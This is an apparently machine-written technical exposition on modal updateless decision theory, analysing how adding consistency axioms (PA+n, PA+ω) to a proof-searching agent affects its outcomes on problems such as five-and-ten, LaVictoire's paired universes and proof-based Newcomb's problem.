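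The level calculation gives a short proof. If φ has boxes nested d deep, it has the same truth value at every level from d up. PA+d proves exactly the closed formulas that hold at all those levels. So PA+d proves φ if that value is "true" and ¬φ if it is "false".

The normal form theorem in Boolos gives the same result. The axiom ¬□ᵈ⊥ makes ⊥, □⊥, …, □ᵈ⊥ all false, so a truth table settles any combination of them. For example, □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ becomes ⊥ ∨ ¬⊥, which is true, so PA+2 proves it.

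Each row of an outcome table is a true closed formula, so PA+n proves the whole table once n is large enough. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, so modal UDT gets the best outcome.

Replacing specially written axioms with ¬□ⁿ⊥ doesn't reduce what the agent can prove, if n is large enough. A true closed formula φ fails at only finitely many levels, and adding it as an axiom makes the agent's searches skip those levels. The handbook chapter *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) uses the formulas □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, each of which is false at level n and true everywhere else. Every true closed formula is equivalent to a conjunction of finitely many of these, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ is the conjunction of the first n. So ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies φ whenever n is greater than the highest level at which φ fails.

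Sergei Artemov showed in 1985 that every logic obtained by adding closed axioms to GL belongs to one of two families. The first adds some set of the formulas □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, and the second adds false axioms. This result became part of a full classification of provability logics, which Saitou and Noguchi have since checked by computer.

However, an agent that can prove more does not always get more. In the earlier problem that was fair but not provably fair, modal UDT got the ten dollars with the axiom □□⊥ → □⊥ but not with PA+n for any n, even though PA+2 proves that axiom. The guarantee for large n depends on provable extensionality, just as the guarantee for the outcome table did.

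### The depth rule

The proof also shows that n can be the depth of the most deeply nested boxes in the outcome table. Any larger n works too, because PA+n still proves the table.

The nesting depth of the problem's formulas is always a safe choice of n. The table's rows come from these formulas by substituting ⊤ and ⊥ for the action variables, which can't make the nesting deeper. So one can choose n without writing out the table or knowing which action is best.

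| Problem | Depth of boxes | Smallest n for which PA+n proves the table |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars for one action, five for the other | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent | 0 | 0 |
| $100 for action 1 if PA is consistent, $50 for action 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten dollars if a₁ ∧ ¬□¬□a₁, five otherwise | 2 | 1 |
| Action 2 best if □□⊥, otherwise action 1 best | 2 | 2 |

The fourth row shows that the rule can overshoot. Substituting ⊤ for a₁ gives ¬□¬□⊤, which has two nested boxes but is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so it settles at level 1. To find the smallest n for which PA+n proves the table, one evaluates the rows level by level and notes where the last change occurs.

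Some problems mention another program whose action is known only through an equation. For these, a safe n is the number of different boxed formulas in the equations, including boxes inside boxes, because the values settle after at most that many levels. The depth of the boxes in the equation may be too small, since solving it can produce deeper nesting.

Modal UDT using PA+d gets the best outcome on every provably extensional problem whose boxes are nested at most d deep. A designer with a finite list of such problems can therefore set d to the greatest depth on the list and use the same agent for all of them.

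### When a stronger system does worse

If n is too small, the theorem does not apply, and increasing n can make the result worse. In the problem in the last row of the table, for example, action 2 is best at levels 0 and 1, where □□⊥ holds, but action 1 is best from level 2 on, so action 1, which is also the default, is truly best. The level tables below are worked calculations, not published results.

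Modal UDT using PA:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | best |
| 2 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | second-best |
| 3 | Action 1 gives the second-best | 1 | best |
| 4 and above | None | 1 (default) | best |

By level 4 each action has led to both outcomes at some lower level, so every search fails. The agent gets the best outcome only because its default happens to be the right action. If the default were action 2, the agent would get the second-best outcome.

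Modal UDT using PA+1, whose searches ignore level 0:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 2 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | second-best |
| 3 | Action 1 gives the second-best | 1 | best |
| 4 and above | Action 2 gives the second-best | 2 | second-best |

The evidence from level 0 has no effect in the stronger system, so the agent takes action 2 only at levels where it leads to the second-best outcome, and PA+1 proves "if I take action 2, I get the second-best outcome". Both this statement and the row of the outcome table it reflects are true. But PA+1 can't prove any outcome for action 1, so the agent takes action 2 and never reaches its default.

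Modal UDT using PA+2:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 2 and above | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | best |

PA+2 proves ¬□□⊥, and with it the whole outcome table, so this agent and all stronger ones get the best outcome whatever their default.

The drop can come much later. Suppose that action 2 is best if □¹⁰⊥ holds and action 1 is best otherwise. With default action 1, the nine agents using PA through PA+8 find no proof and get the best outcome by default. The agent using PA+9 takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome, and from PA+10 on every agent gets the best. Testing the agent at several strengths therefore can't replace checking the depth, even if the agent succeeds in every test.

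With only two actions and two outcomes, a lucky default is all that extra strength can spoil. If modal UDT using PA+n finds a proof that some action gives the best outcome, every stronger version finds one too. With three outcomes this is no longer so. Suppose that the best outcome, $20, can't happen, and that action 1 pays ten dollars except at level 1:

- $20: ⊥
- $10: a₁ ∧ (□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥)
- Nothing: in all other cases

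Action 1 truly pays ten dollars and action 2 pays nothing.

| Level | PA: first successful search | PA: action and payment | PA+1: first successful search | PA+1: action and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives $20 | 1, $10 | Action 1 gives $20 | 1, $10 |
| 1 | Action 2 gives $20 | 2, nothing | Action 1 gives $20 | 1, nothing |
| 2 | Action 1 gives $10 | 1, $10 | Action 2 gives $20 | 2, nothing |
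| 3 | Action 1 gives $10 | 1, $10 | Action 1 gives nothing | 1, $10 |
| 4 and above | Action 1 gives $10 | 1, $10 | Action 2 gives nothing | 2, nothing |

The agent using PA gets ten dollars because it proves that action 1 pays ten dollars, and its default plays no part. The proof exists because the agent happens to take action 2 at level 1, the only level where action 1 pays nothing. The agent using PA+1 takes action 1 at that level, so it can't prove that action 1 pays ten dollars, and it gets nothing. PA+2 ignores level 1, and its agent gets ten dollars again, as the depth rule guarantees.

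### Why no number is enough for every problem

The failure of PA+1 on the □□⊥ problem has a counterpart for every n. Let action 2 be best if □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds, and otherwise let action 1 be best. For modal UDT using PA+n, the level table is the one for PA+1 with the levels shifted:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to n | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
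| n + 1 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | second-best |
| n + 2 | Action 1 gives the second-best | 1 | best |
| n + 3 and above | Action 2 gives the second-best | 2 | second-best |

So for every n there is a provably extensional problem on which PA+n is too weak. Its boxes are nested n + 1 deep, one more than the depth rule allows for PA+n. A smaller n than the rule requires therefore doesn't guarantee success in general, though it is enough for some problems.

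Each added consistency axiom enlarges the set of problems on which the theorem guarantees success, because PA+(n+1) can prove everything PA+n can about an outcome table, and each step adds new tables. The set of problems on which the agents actually succeed doesn't always grow, because a stronger agent can fail on a problem where a weaker one succeeds by default.

On the agent-punishing problems, each extra axiom does help. The two-action, two-outcome problem built against PA makes action 2 best at level 0, action 1 best at level 1, and action 2 best from level 2 on. Modal UDT using PA gets the second-best outcome there. Modal UDT using PA+1 does better:

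| Level | Best action | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | 1 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | best |
| 2 | 2 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 3 and above | 2 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | best |

This success comes one step before the theorem guarantees it. Modal UDT takes action 1 at levels 1 and 2, so the statement "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" holds there only because its "if" part is false. PA+1 can therefore prove this statement, even though it can't prove that an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome, because such an agent fails at level 1.

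The same calculation works for the problem built against PA+n. The agents from PA to PA+n all get the second-best outcome, and those from PA+(n+1) on get the best.

Barasz and colleagues had found a similar limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each number K, they define an agent called WaitFairBot, which cooperates if ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is true and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The first condition fails at levels 0 to K, so WaitFairBot acts just like DefectBot at those levels. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some level on. If K is above that level, the agent is still defecting against WaitFairBot at level K, so WaitFairBot's proof search fails and the two never cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe this as a modal agent having only a finite amount of predictive power.

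### Using all the PA+n together

If no single n is enough, one can try giving the agent all the consistency axioms. The resulting system, called PA+ω, is PA together with ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, so PA+ω proves a sentence exactly when some PA+n proves it. It therefore decides every closed GL formula.

An agent that searches for proofs in PA+ω gets the best outcome on every provably extensional problem, with no n to choose. The only change to the earlier proof is that the sentences A₁, …, Aₘ for the agent's action now come from the diagonal lemma, in its version for several sentences. They are sentences of arithmetic, and PA proves that exactly one of them is true. GL proves the extensionality condition for all variables, so PA proves it for these sentences too, even if they don't correspond to formulas of GL. The rest of the proof still works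 because PA+ω proves the outcome table and all the axioms of PA+ω are true.

The theorem that every modal decision theory fails on some provably extensional problem doesn't apply to the new agent, because the agent isn't a modal decision theory. "PA+ω proves φ" means that □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ) holds for some n. This is an infinite disjunction, which a GL formula can't contain. *Well-orders in the transfinite Japaridze algebra II* (Fernández-Duque and Joosten, 2012) states the general fact that one box can define any finite number of consistency steps, but not infinitely many.

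A problem can defeat this agent only if it refers to provability in PA+ω, the agent's own, stronger proof system. Let △φ mean "PA+ω proves φ". If problems may contain △ as well as □, the agent-punishing construction again produces a fair problem on which the agent using PA+ω gets the second-best outcome.

The whole analysis also works with PA+ω in place of PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL describes provability in any theory that is strong enough and proves no false statement that some number has a mechanically checkable property. PA+ω meets both conditions. The level calculations therefore hold with △ instead of □, and the table for PA+1 on the problem built against PA has an exact counterpart. An agent that adds the consistency of PA+ω to its axioms gets the best outcome on the problem built against PA+ω, but there is also an agent-punishing problem built against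 that agent.

Problems that combine □ and △ need a logic with both boxes. Japaridze and de Jongh note that no single system is *the* logic of two provability operators, since the right one depends on the pair of theories. Lev Beklemishev's *On bimodal logics of provability* (1994) covers pairs in which the second theory adds only statements of the same logical form as a consistency statement, and proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n, where □ is provability in the first theory. It gives axioms and decision procedures for two main cases, one where the second theory needs only finitely many extra axioms and one where it proves the consistency of each of its own finite parts. PA+ω belongs to the second case, because PA+(n+1) proves that PA+n is consistent. Beklemishev's *Provability logics for natural turing progressions of arithmetical theories* uses many boxes for theories built by repeatedly adding consistency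 statements.

The system's strength depends on how the infinitely many axioms are written. PA+ω has a separate axiom for each n, but one could instead add the single sentence "for every n, PA+n is consistent". This sentence is stronger. Any contradiction in PA+ω would already be a contradiction in some PA+n, so the sentence implies that PA+ω is consistent, which PA+ω itself can't prove. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) compares the same two definitions over a weaker base theory and finds that they differ by one step at each infinite stage. An agent that uses the single sentence is one step stronger than the agent using PA+ω, and strong enough for the problem built against PA+ω.

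### Going beyond PA+ω

The process can continue past PA+ω. At each step, one adds the consistency of the theory reached so far as an axiom. After infinitely many steps, one combines all the earlier theories and continues, using infinite ordinal numbers to count the steps. Alan Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral dissertation.

When n is finite, there is only one natural way to add n consistency axioms. Past the finite stages, we can refer to an ordinal in arithmetic only through a notation for it, and two notations for the same ordinal can lead to theories that prove different things. Turing's completeness theorem relies on this dependence on notation. For any true statement that every number has some mechanically checkable property, such as a true consistency statement, iterating consistency along a suitable notation gives a theory that proves it.

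This theorem does not show how to build an agent that can establish any fact of this kind, because it relies on choosing a notation that behaves as intended only if the statement is true. To know that the notation is a good one, one must already know the statement. A designer who chose such a notation for an agent would be in the same position as one who writes the outcome table in as an axiom. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains this limitation and points out that Turing was careful not to overstate what the theorem shows. Solomon Feferman later turned from consistency to stronger additions called reflection principles, which assert that what a theory proves is true.

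Modal UDT needs nothing stronger than consistency axioms on ordinary modal decision problems. Finitely many of them are enough for each problem, and PA+ω, which includes them all, is enough for every problem. These axioms also prove each instance of reflection for closed formulas. If φ is closed, then □φ → φ is a true closed formula, so some PA+n proves it.

### What each extra axiom costs

Adding axioms lengthens the agent's formula by only one box per step. The greater drawback is that the agent's choices then depend on the truth of every axiom added. Someone who believes that everything PA proves is true can accept all the formulas ¬□ⁿ⊥, since they follow from that belief. Believing only that PA is consistent gives a reason to accept ¬□⊥, but not yet ¬□□⊥, because a consistent theory can prove false statements, including that it is inconsistent.

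Japaridze and de Jongh define the *height* of a theory as the number of times consistency must be added before the theory becomes inconsistent. An inconsistent theory has height 0. PA with the extra axiom □⊥ has height 1 because it is consistent, but adding its consistency produces a contradiction. PA has infinite height because it is sound. If its height were some finite number h, PA+h would prove everything, and modal UDT using PA+h or anything stronger would take action 1 on every problem.

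The agent can't determine for itself how many consistency axioms to add, because no PA+n proves the next axiom in the series. The designer, working outside the agent, uses the depth rule to choose the number for a given problem.

A comment under *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests an agent that finds how strong a proof system it needs. The agent first tries PA. If PA can't prove any outcome for some action, the agent moves on to PA+1, and so on up to a fixed limit. The hope was that such agents would approach optimality as the limit grows, though by a standard that compares an agent's own possible actions rather than different agents.

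The idea works on the □□⊥ problem. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove an outcome for every action, so the agent goes on to PA+2 and gets the best outcome. The idea fails by comparison with other agents on the problem built against plain PA. Because of the spurious proof about action 2, PA proves an outcome for every action, so the agent never tries PA+1 and gets the second-best outcome, however high its limit is.

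## Problems in which the environment predicts the agent by proof

A predictor or an opponent in a game may search for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running the agent's program. The action variable then appears inside a box, and the problem is usually no longer provably extensional. Modal UDT still takes a definite action, because the fixed point theorem requires only the agent's variables to be boxed. But the proof that this action is optimal no longer works.

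The optimality argument for fair problems fails here at the step that concerns the agent's own outcome. PA can still show that if modal UDT takes action i, its action formulas have the same truth values as those of the agent that always takes action i. On a fair problem, PA could conclude that the two agents get the same outcome. In general, GL gives only a weaker rule: two agents get the same outcome if they take the same action and PA proves that they take the same action. PA always proves what a constant agent does, so modal UDT can apply the constant agent's outcome to itself only if it can show that Aᵢ implies □Aᵢ ("if I take action i, then PA proves that I take action i"). It often can't show this, because its choice depends on earlier searches having failed, and PA can't prove that any search fails.

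The comparative theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* has the same weakness, because its proof uses extensionality twice, first to replace the rival with a constant agent and then to replace the constant agent with modal UDT.

### Two universes that no modal agent can win together

A broken proof might still have a true conclusion. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the 2014 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, worked out a counterexample with Herreshoff. It has two actions, two outcomes called good and bad, and two universes:

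- Universe 1 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the bad outcome otherwise. Its formulas are □a₁ and ¬□a₁.
- Universe 2 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 2, and the bad outcome otherwise. Its formulas are □a₂ and ¬□a₂.

The agent that always takes action 1 wins universe 1, and the agent that always takes action 2 wins universe 2, but no modal decision theory wins both. To see why, let T be any modal decision theory.

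1. If PA is inconsistent, T takes the same action in both universes. Every variable in T is inside a box, and an inconsistent PA proves everything, so every box is true. We can then replace each outermost boxed formula in T with ⊤. No variables remain, so it makes no difference which universe T is in. PA can carry out this argument.
2. Suppose T wins both universes. Then PA proves that T takes action 1 in universe 1, and PA proves that T takes action 2 in universe 2.
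3. So PA proves that T acts differently in the two universes. By step 1, PA also proves that this can't happen if PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves ¬□⊥.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥. So T does not win both universes.

The level calculation gives the same result more quickly. PA proves a closed formula only if it holds at every level, so T must take action 1 at level 0 to win universe 1 and action 2 at level 0 to win universe 2. But every box is true at level 0, so T takes the same action in both universes and cannot win both.

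No modal decision theory is best on every fair problem, but the known proof uses a different problem for each theory. Here the same two universes defeat every theory, and their boxes are nested only one deep. On *fair* problems of that depth, modal UDT using PA+1 always gets the best outcome.

Modal UDT wins universe 1, since it takes action 1 at every level. In universe 2, modal UDT using PA does this:

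| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives the good outcome | 1 | good |
| 1 | Action 1 gives the good outcome | 1 | bad |
| 2 | Action 2 gives the good outcome | 2 | bad |
| 3 and above | Action 2 gives the bad outcome | 2 | bad |

The agent ends up taking action 2, as the winning constant agent does. But it takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1, so PA can't prove that it takes action 2, and the agent gets the bad outcome.

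Adding an axiom φ to the agent's proof system doesn't help. Whatever φ is, all the agent's searches succeed at level 0, and it takes action 1 there, so PA never proves that the agent takes action 2. The agent that uses PA+ω fails for the same reason, since PA+ω would prove everything if PA were inconsistent. On fair problems, by contrast, some true axiom always gives modal UDT the best outcome.

The comparative theorem also fails here. PA proves that the agent that always takes action 2 does so and gets the good outcome in universe 2, yet modal UDT using PA does worse than that agent.

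If modal UDT tries action 2 first, it wins universe 2 but loses universe 1. On a fair problem, a well-informed agent gets the best outcome whichever action it tries first.

The two universes can also represent opponents in a game. Universe 1 behaves like FairBot, where "good" means that the opponent cooperates and action 1 means that the agent cooperates. Universe 2 is a reversed FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the agent defects. No modal agent can get both opponents to cooperate. LaVictoire said we might think of the fair problems as "truly one-player", and presented this pair of opponents as one of several obstacles to optimality in games between modal agents.

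LaVictoire was also unhappy with the name "modal UDT", because the agent does not do what updateless decision theory is supposed to do. The theory was meant for worlds that contain predictions of the agent, and the pair shows that modal UDT can fail in very simple worlds of this kind.

The impossibility concerns modal decision theories, which can use only what is provable about the universe's outcomes. An ordinary program that can read the universe's source code could contain the instruction "if this is the text of universe 1, take action 1; if it is the text of universe 2, take action 2". PA proves what this program does in each universe, so the program wins in both. But someone has to write the right answers into it beforehand, so it is not a general method for making decisions.

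### The same pair with a stronger predictor

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asks whether the result still holds if the two universes search for proofs in PA+100 instead of PA. LaVictoire's proof does not carry over as it stands, because its last step relies on PA being unable to prove ¬□⊥, which PA+100 does prove.

The commenter then calls the new problem trivial, because an agent can win both universes by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also suggests a generalization to N actions, where for each action there is a universe that rewards the agent if PA+M proves that it takes that action. The commenter thinks some decision theory wins all N universes if and only if M ≥ N − 1. With two actions, any M ≥ 1 would then be enough.

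By the level calculation, however, no modal decision theory can win in both universes. A search in PA+M has nothing to check at levels 0 to M, so both universes give the good outcome at those levels, whatever the agent does. A modal decision theory's action at level M depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, which are all good, so the theory takes the same action at level M in both universes. But to win universe 1 it must take action 1 at every level from M up, and to win universe 2 it must take action 2 at all those levels.

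So no modal decision theory wins both universes, however large M is. LaVictoire's result is the case M = 0.

The comment's suggestion goes wrong, for example, when both universes use PA+1 and the agent takes action 1 if PA proves that the good outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise.

| Level | Universe 1: action | Universe 1: outcome | Universe 2: action | Universe 2: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
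| 0 | 1 | good | 1 | good |
| 1 | 1 | good | 1 | good |
| 2 | 1 | good | 1 | bad |
| 3 and above | 1 | good | 2 | bad |

The agent's search succeeds in universe 1 and fails in universe 2, so the agent takes a different action in each, as the comment intends. But the difference appears only at level 3, and a proof in PA+1 must also cover levels 1 and 2. With PA+100 instead, the difference appears at level 102, and a proof must cover every level from 100 up.

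The suggestion does work for a slightly different pair. Let both universes use PA+1, but let universe 2 also require PA to be consistent before it gives the good outcome:

¬□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → a₂).

Because PA is consistent, the extra condition doesn't change what a constant agent receives. It does change the outcome at level 0, which is now bad in universe 2 and still good in universe 1. From level 1 on, the agent's search for a proof of the good outcome therefore fails in universe 2, and it takes action 2. PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2 there, so the agent gets the good outcome in both universes. If the predictors used plain PA, this agent would fail in universe 2, because it takes action 1 at level 0.

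A stronger predictor therefore helps only if the universes differ at some level below M. Even for such universes, the rule M ≥ N − 1 is stricter than necessary. Each level below M can have a good or a bad outcome, which gives 2ᴹ possible patterns, and boxed formulas can tell all of them apart. With M = 2, the four patterns are enough to mark four universes that each reward a different action, while the comment's rule would require M = 3.

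### A five-and-ten problem with a prediction

LaVictoire's universes can give different outcomes to two agents that take the same action. Fallenstein found that modal UDT can fail even when this never happens. The problem is the version of five-and-ten that served earlier as an example of a problem that is fair in fact but not provably so. Action 2 pays five dollars, and action 1 pays ten, or nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it. Every agent that takes action 1 in fact gets ten dollars, but modal UDT using PA takes the five:

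| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | nothing |
| 1 | Action 2 gives ten | 2 | five |
| 2 and above | Action 2 gives five | 2 | five |

Fallenstein proved this without levels, using Löb's theorem. Let A₁ and A₂ be the formulas for modal UDT's action, and let X be the statement A₁ → □¬A₁, which means "if I take action 1, then PA proves that I don't". The proof shows that PA ⊢ □X → X.

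1. Suppose PA proves X. If the agent takes action 1 and PA proves that it doesn't, the payment is nothing. So PA proves "if I take action 1, I get nothing".
2. PA also proves "if I take action 2, I get five dollars", so the agent's search ends there at the latest. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if it has found a proof that action 1 pays ten, or a proof that action 1 pays five.
3. Suppose the agent does take action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays nothing and also that it pays ten or that it pays five. These payments exclude one another, so PA proves that the agent does not take action 1.
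4. Steps 2 and 3 derive X from the assumption that PA proves X. PA can carry out this derivation, so PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

If the agent took action 1, then by X, PA would prove a false statement about it. Since PA is sound, the agent takes action 2.

This failure is harder for the agent to detect than a gap in its knowledge. PA proves that action 2 yields five and that action 1 yields zero. It proves no other outcome for either action and doesn't rule out either action, so an agent that reasons in PA seems to know exactly what each action leads to. On a fair problem where PA proves the outcome table, such a list of outcomes would be correct unless the agent gets the top outcome anyway. Here the entry for action 1 is wrong, because any agent that takes action 1 gets ten.

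The table shows where the mistaken entry comes from. Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and so "proves" that the agent won't take it. Fallenstein describes the agent as judging an action by the "impossible possible worlds" in which it takes that action. These worlds are models of PA, structures in which all of PA's axioms hold but other statements may be true or false differently than for the ordinary natural numbers. This agent takes action 1 only in models that contain a supposed proof that it doesn't. Fallenstein traces this to the chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly.

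#### Raising the agent's strength, then the predictor's

Fallenstein's text is inconsistent about stronger agents. An early passage says that modal UDT fails on this problem with stronger proof systems too, and a later one says that the proof covers only PA. The level calculation supports the later passage. Modal UDT using PA+1 ignores level 0, the only level where action 1 pays nothing:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
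|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | nothing |
| 1 and above | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | ten |

Every stronger PA+n gets ten dollars too. But suppose the environment also moves up to PA+1, so that action 1 pays nothing if PA+1 proves that the agent won't take it. The prediction then holds trivially at level 1 as well as level 0, and modal UDT using PA+1 fails as before:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
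|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | Action 2 gives ten | 2 | five |
| 3 and above | Action 2 gives five | 2 | five |

This is the table for PA with everything one level higher. The same shift happens whenever the agent and environment both use PA+n, so for each n there is a version of the problem in which modal UDT using PA+n takes the five.

PA+1's success against the original environment also depends on how the actions are numbered, which Fallenstein's discussion doesn't consider. If we swap the numbers, action 1 is the safe five dollars and action 2 pays ten unless PA proves that the agent won't take it. Modal UDT then acts as it did in the similar problem used earlier to show why fairness has to be provable. For every n, the agent using PA+n takes action 2 and gets nothing at level n + 1, so PA+n can't prove that action 2 pays ten, and the agent ends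 up with five dollars. With this numbering, no number of consistency axioms solves the problem, even though the environment uses only PA. The axiom □□⊥ → □⊥ solves both problems by making the agent's searches skip level 1.

No axiom could do this for modal UDT in LaVictoire's universe 2, where PA has to prove that the agent takes action 2. The agent must therefore take action 2 at every level, including level 0. The five-and-ten problem requires only that PA *not* prove that the agent avoids the risky action, so it is enough for the agent to take that action at a single level.

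### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In the proof-based version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. As before, one-boxing is action 1, so the agent tries it first. Modal UDT takes its default action here, as Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell program computed and the level calculation confirms.

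| Level | First successful search | Action | Second box | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box gives $1,001,000 | One box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One box gives $1,000,000 | One box | empty | nothing |
| 4 and above | None | Default | empty | $1,000 or nothing |

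By level 4, one-boxing has led to both $1,000,000 and nothing, and two-boxing has led to both $1,001,000 and $1,000. PA therefore can't prove which payment either action leads to, so the agent takes its default action. Using PA+n instead of PA only moves this pattern up by n levels.

The second box is empty whichever default the designer chose. An agent whose default is to take both boxes gets $1,000. One whose default is to take one box gets nothing, because the predictor needs a proof that the agent takes one box, and PA can't prove that the agent's searches will all fail.

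When the predictor runs the agent, the universe's source code fixes one payment for each action, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows that the agent's proof system never proves a different payment. If the predictor searches for proofs instead, the source code allows two possible payments for each action, and what PA can prove about the agent determines which one it gets.

Modal UDT would not get the million whichever true axiom φ we added to PA. Suppose the agent uses PA+φ and PA proves that the agent takes one box. Then PA+φ proves that the agent does not take both boxes, and so vacuously proves "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000". The agent's search for the top outcome therefore succeeds, and since PA+φ proves only true statements, the agent gets $1,001,000. But it can get that amount only by taking both boxes while PA proves that it takes one, which is impossible because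 PA is sound. So PA does not prove that the agent takes one box, and the second box is empty.

The argument depends on φ being true. If φ is ⊥, the agent's system proves everything, so the agent takes action 1 whatever the problem is. PA can prove this, so the agent gets the million. It succeeds only because it is the same as an agent that always takes one box, not because of its searches.

The default action also matters only because one-boxing comes first. If two-boxing is action 1 instead, modal UDT using PA does this:

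| Level | First successful search | Action | Second box | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | One box gives $1,001,000 | One box | empty | nothing |
| 3 and above | One box gives nothing | One box | empty | nothing |

The agent now takes one box because it can prove that doing so pays nothing, and it can prove no other payment for either action. Since it has found a proof, it never reaches its default. With the actions in this order, modal UDT using PA+1 or any stronger PA+n proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000, and gets that amount.

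In both orders, PA proves that an agent that takes both boxes gets *at least* $1,000, but modal UDT can't use this fact because it searches only for proofs of exact outcomes. A comment under cousin_it's post suggests searching for lower bounds on expected values instead, to handle uncertain payoffs. Here, if the agent similarly searches for proofs that an action leads to a given outcome *or a better one*, it stops at the latest when it proves that taking both boxes gives at least $1,000. It then gets $1,000 whatever its default action and whichever action it tries first. It still can't get the million, because the argument against that also applies to lower bounds.

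## When predictor and agent differ in strength

In the proof-based version of Newcomb's problem, PA can't predict what modal UDT does, because it can't prove that the agent's searches fail. A predictor with more axioms can prove more such failures. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even a predictor with far more axioms than the agent doesn't always predict the agent's action, and that the agent doesn't always do well with such a predictor.

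### Searches that grow stronger

Ordinary modal UDT uses the same system, PA+n, for every search. *Escalating modal UDT* uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, adding one consistency axiom each time a search fails. It makes finitely many searches, each of the form □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ), so it is still a modal decision theory, and LaVictoire's pair of universes defeats it too.

The extra axioms let later searches use the fact that earlier ones failed. Suppose action 1 can't lead to the top outcome, but PA+1 proves "if I take action 1, the top outcome occurs". Then PA+1 proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. But the agent searches for this proof first, so finding it makes the agent take action 1, and PA+1 can prove that too, which would make it inconsistent. PA+2 has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, so it proves that the first search failed, which PA+1 can't do.

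This helps in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs in PA. With one-boxing as action 1, ordinary modal UDT ends up taking its default action there, whatever n is. The level calculation for the escalating agent gives:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Second box | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | PA+1: one box gives $1,001,000 | One box | full | $1,000,000 |
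| 2 | PA+2: both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 3 | PA+2: both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 4 | PA+3: one box gives $1,000,000 | One box | empty | nothing |
| 5 | PA+4: both boxes give $1,000,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 6 | PA+5: one box gives $1,000 | One box | empty | nothing |
| 7 and above | PA+6: both boxes give $1,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

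The second box is empty at every level from 3 up, so PA+6 proves that taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000. The agent gets $1,000 whatever its default, and also if it tries two-boxing first.

### LaVictoire's conjecture

Let m be larger than the number of searches the escalating agent makes. LaVictoire considered environments whose payment is a simple function of the agent's action and of which actions PA+m proves the agent takes. The conjecture was that in all of them:

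1. The predictor is right. If the agent takes action i, PA+m proves that it does.
2. The agent takes the action that pays best, given that the predictor is right.

Two small environments refute the two parts. Each has two actions and three possible payments (ten dollars, five dollars or nothing), so the agent makes at most six searches. In both environments, the predictor uses PA+100 and action 2 pays five dollars.

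In the first environment, action 1 pays ten dollars if the predictor, PA+100, proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent can collect the ten dollars only if this prediction is wrong. If the agent's first search found a proof that action 1 pays ten, the agent would take action 1, and PA+100 would have to prove the false statement that it takes action 2. So the first search fails. The next two searches look for proofs that action 2 pays ten and that action 1 pays five. They also fail, because either proof would mean that the agent's system proves something false. The fourth search finds a proof that action 2 pays five, so the agent takes action 2.

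PA+100 can't prove this:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | PA+1: action 1 gives ten | 1 | ten |
| 101 | PA+1: action 1 gives ten | 1 | nothing |
| 102 | PA+2: action 2 gives ten | 2 | five |
| 103 and above | PA+4: action 2 gives five | 2 | five |

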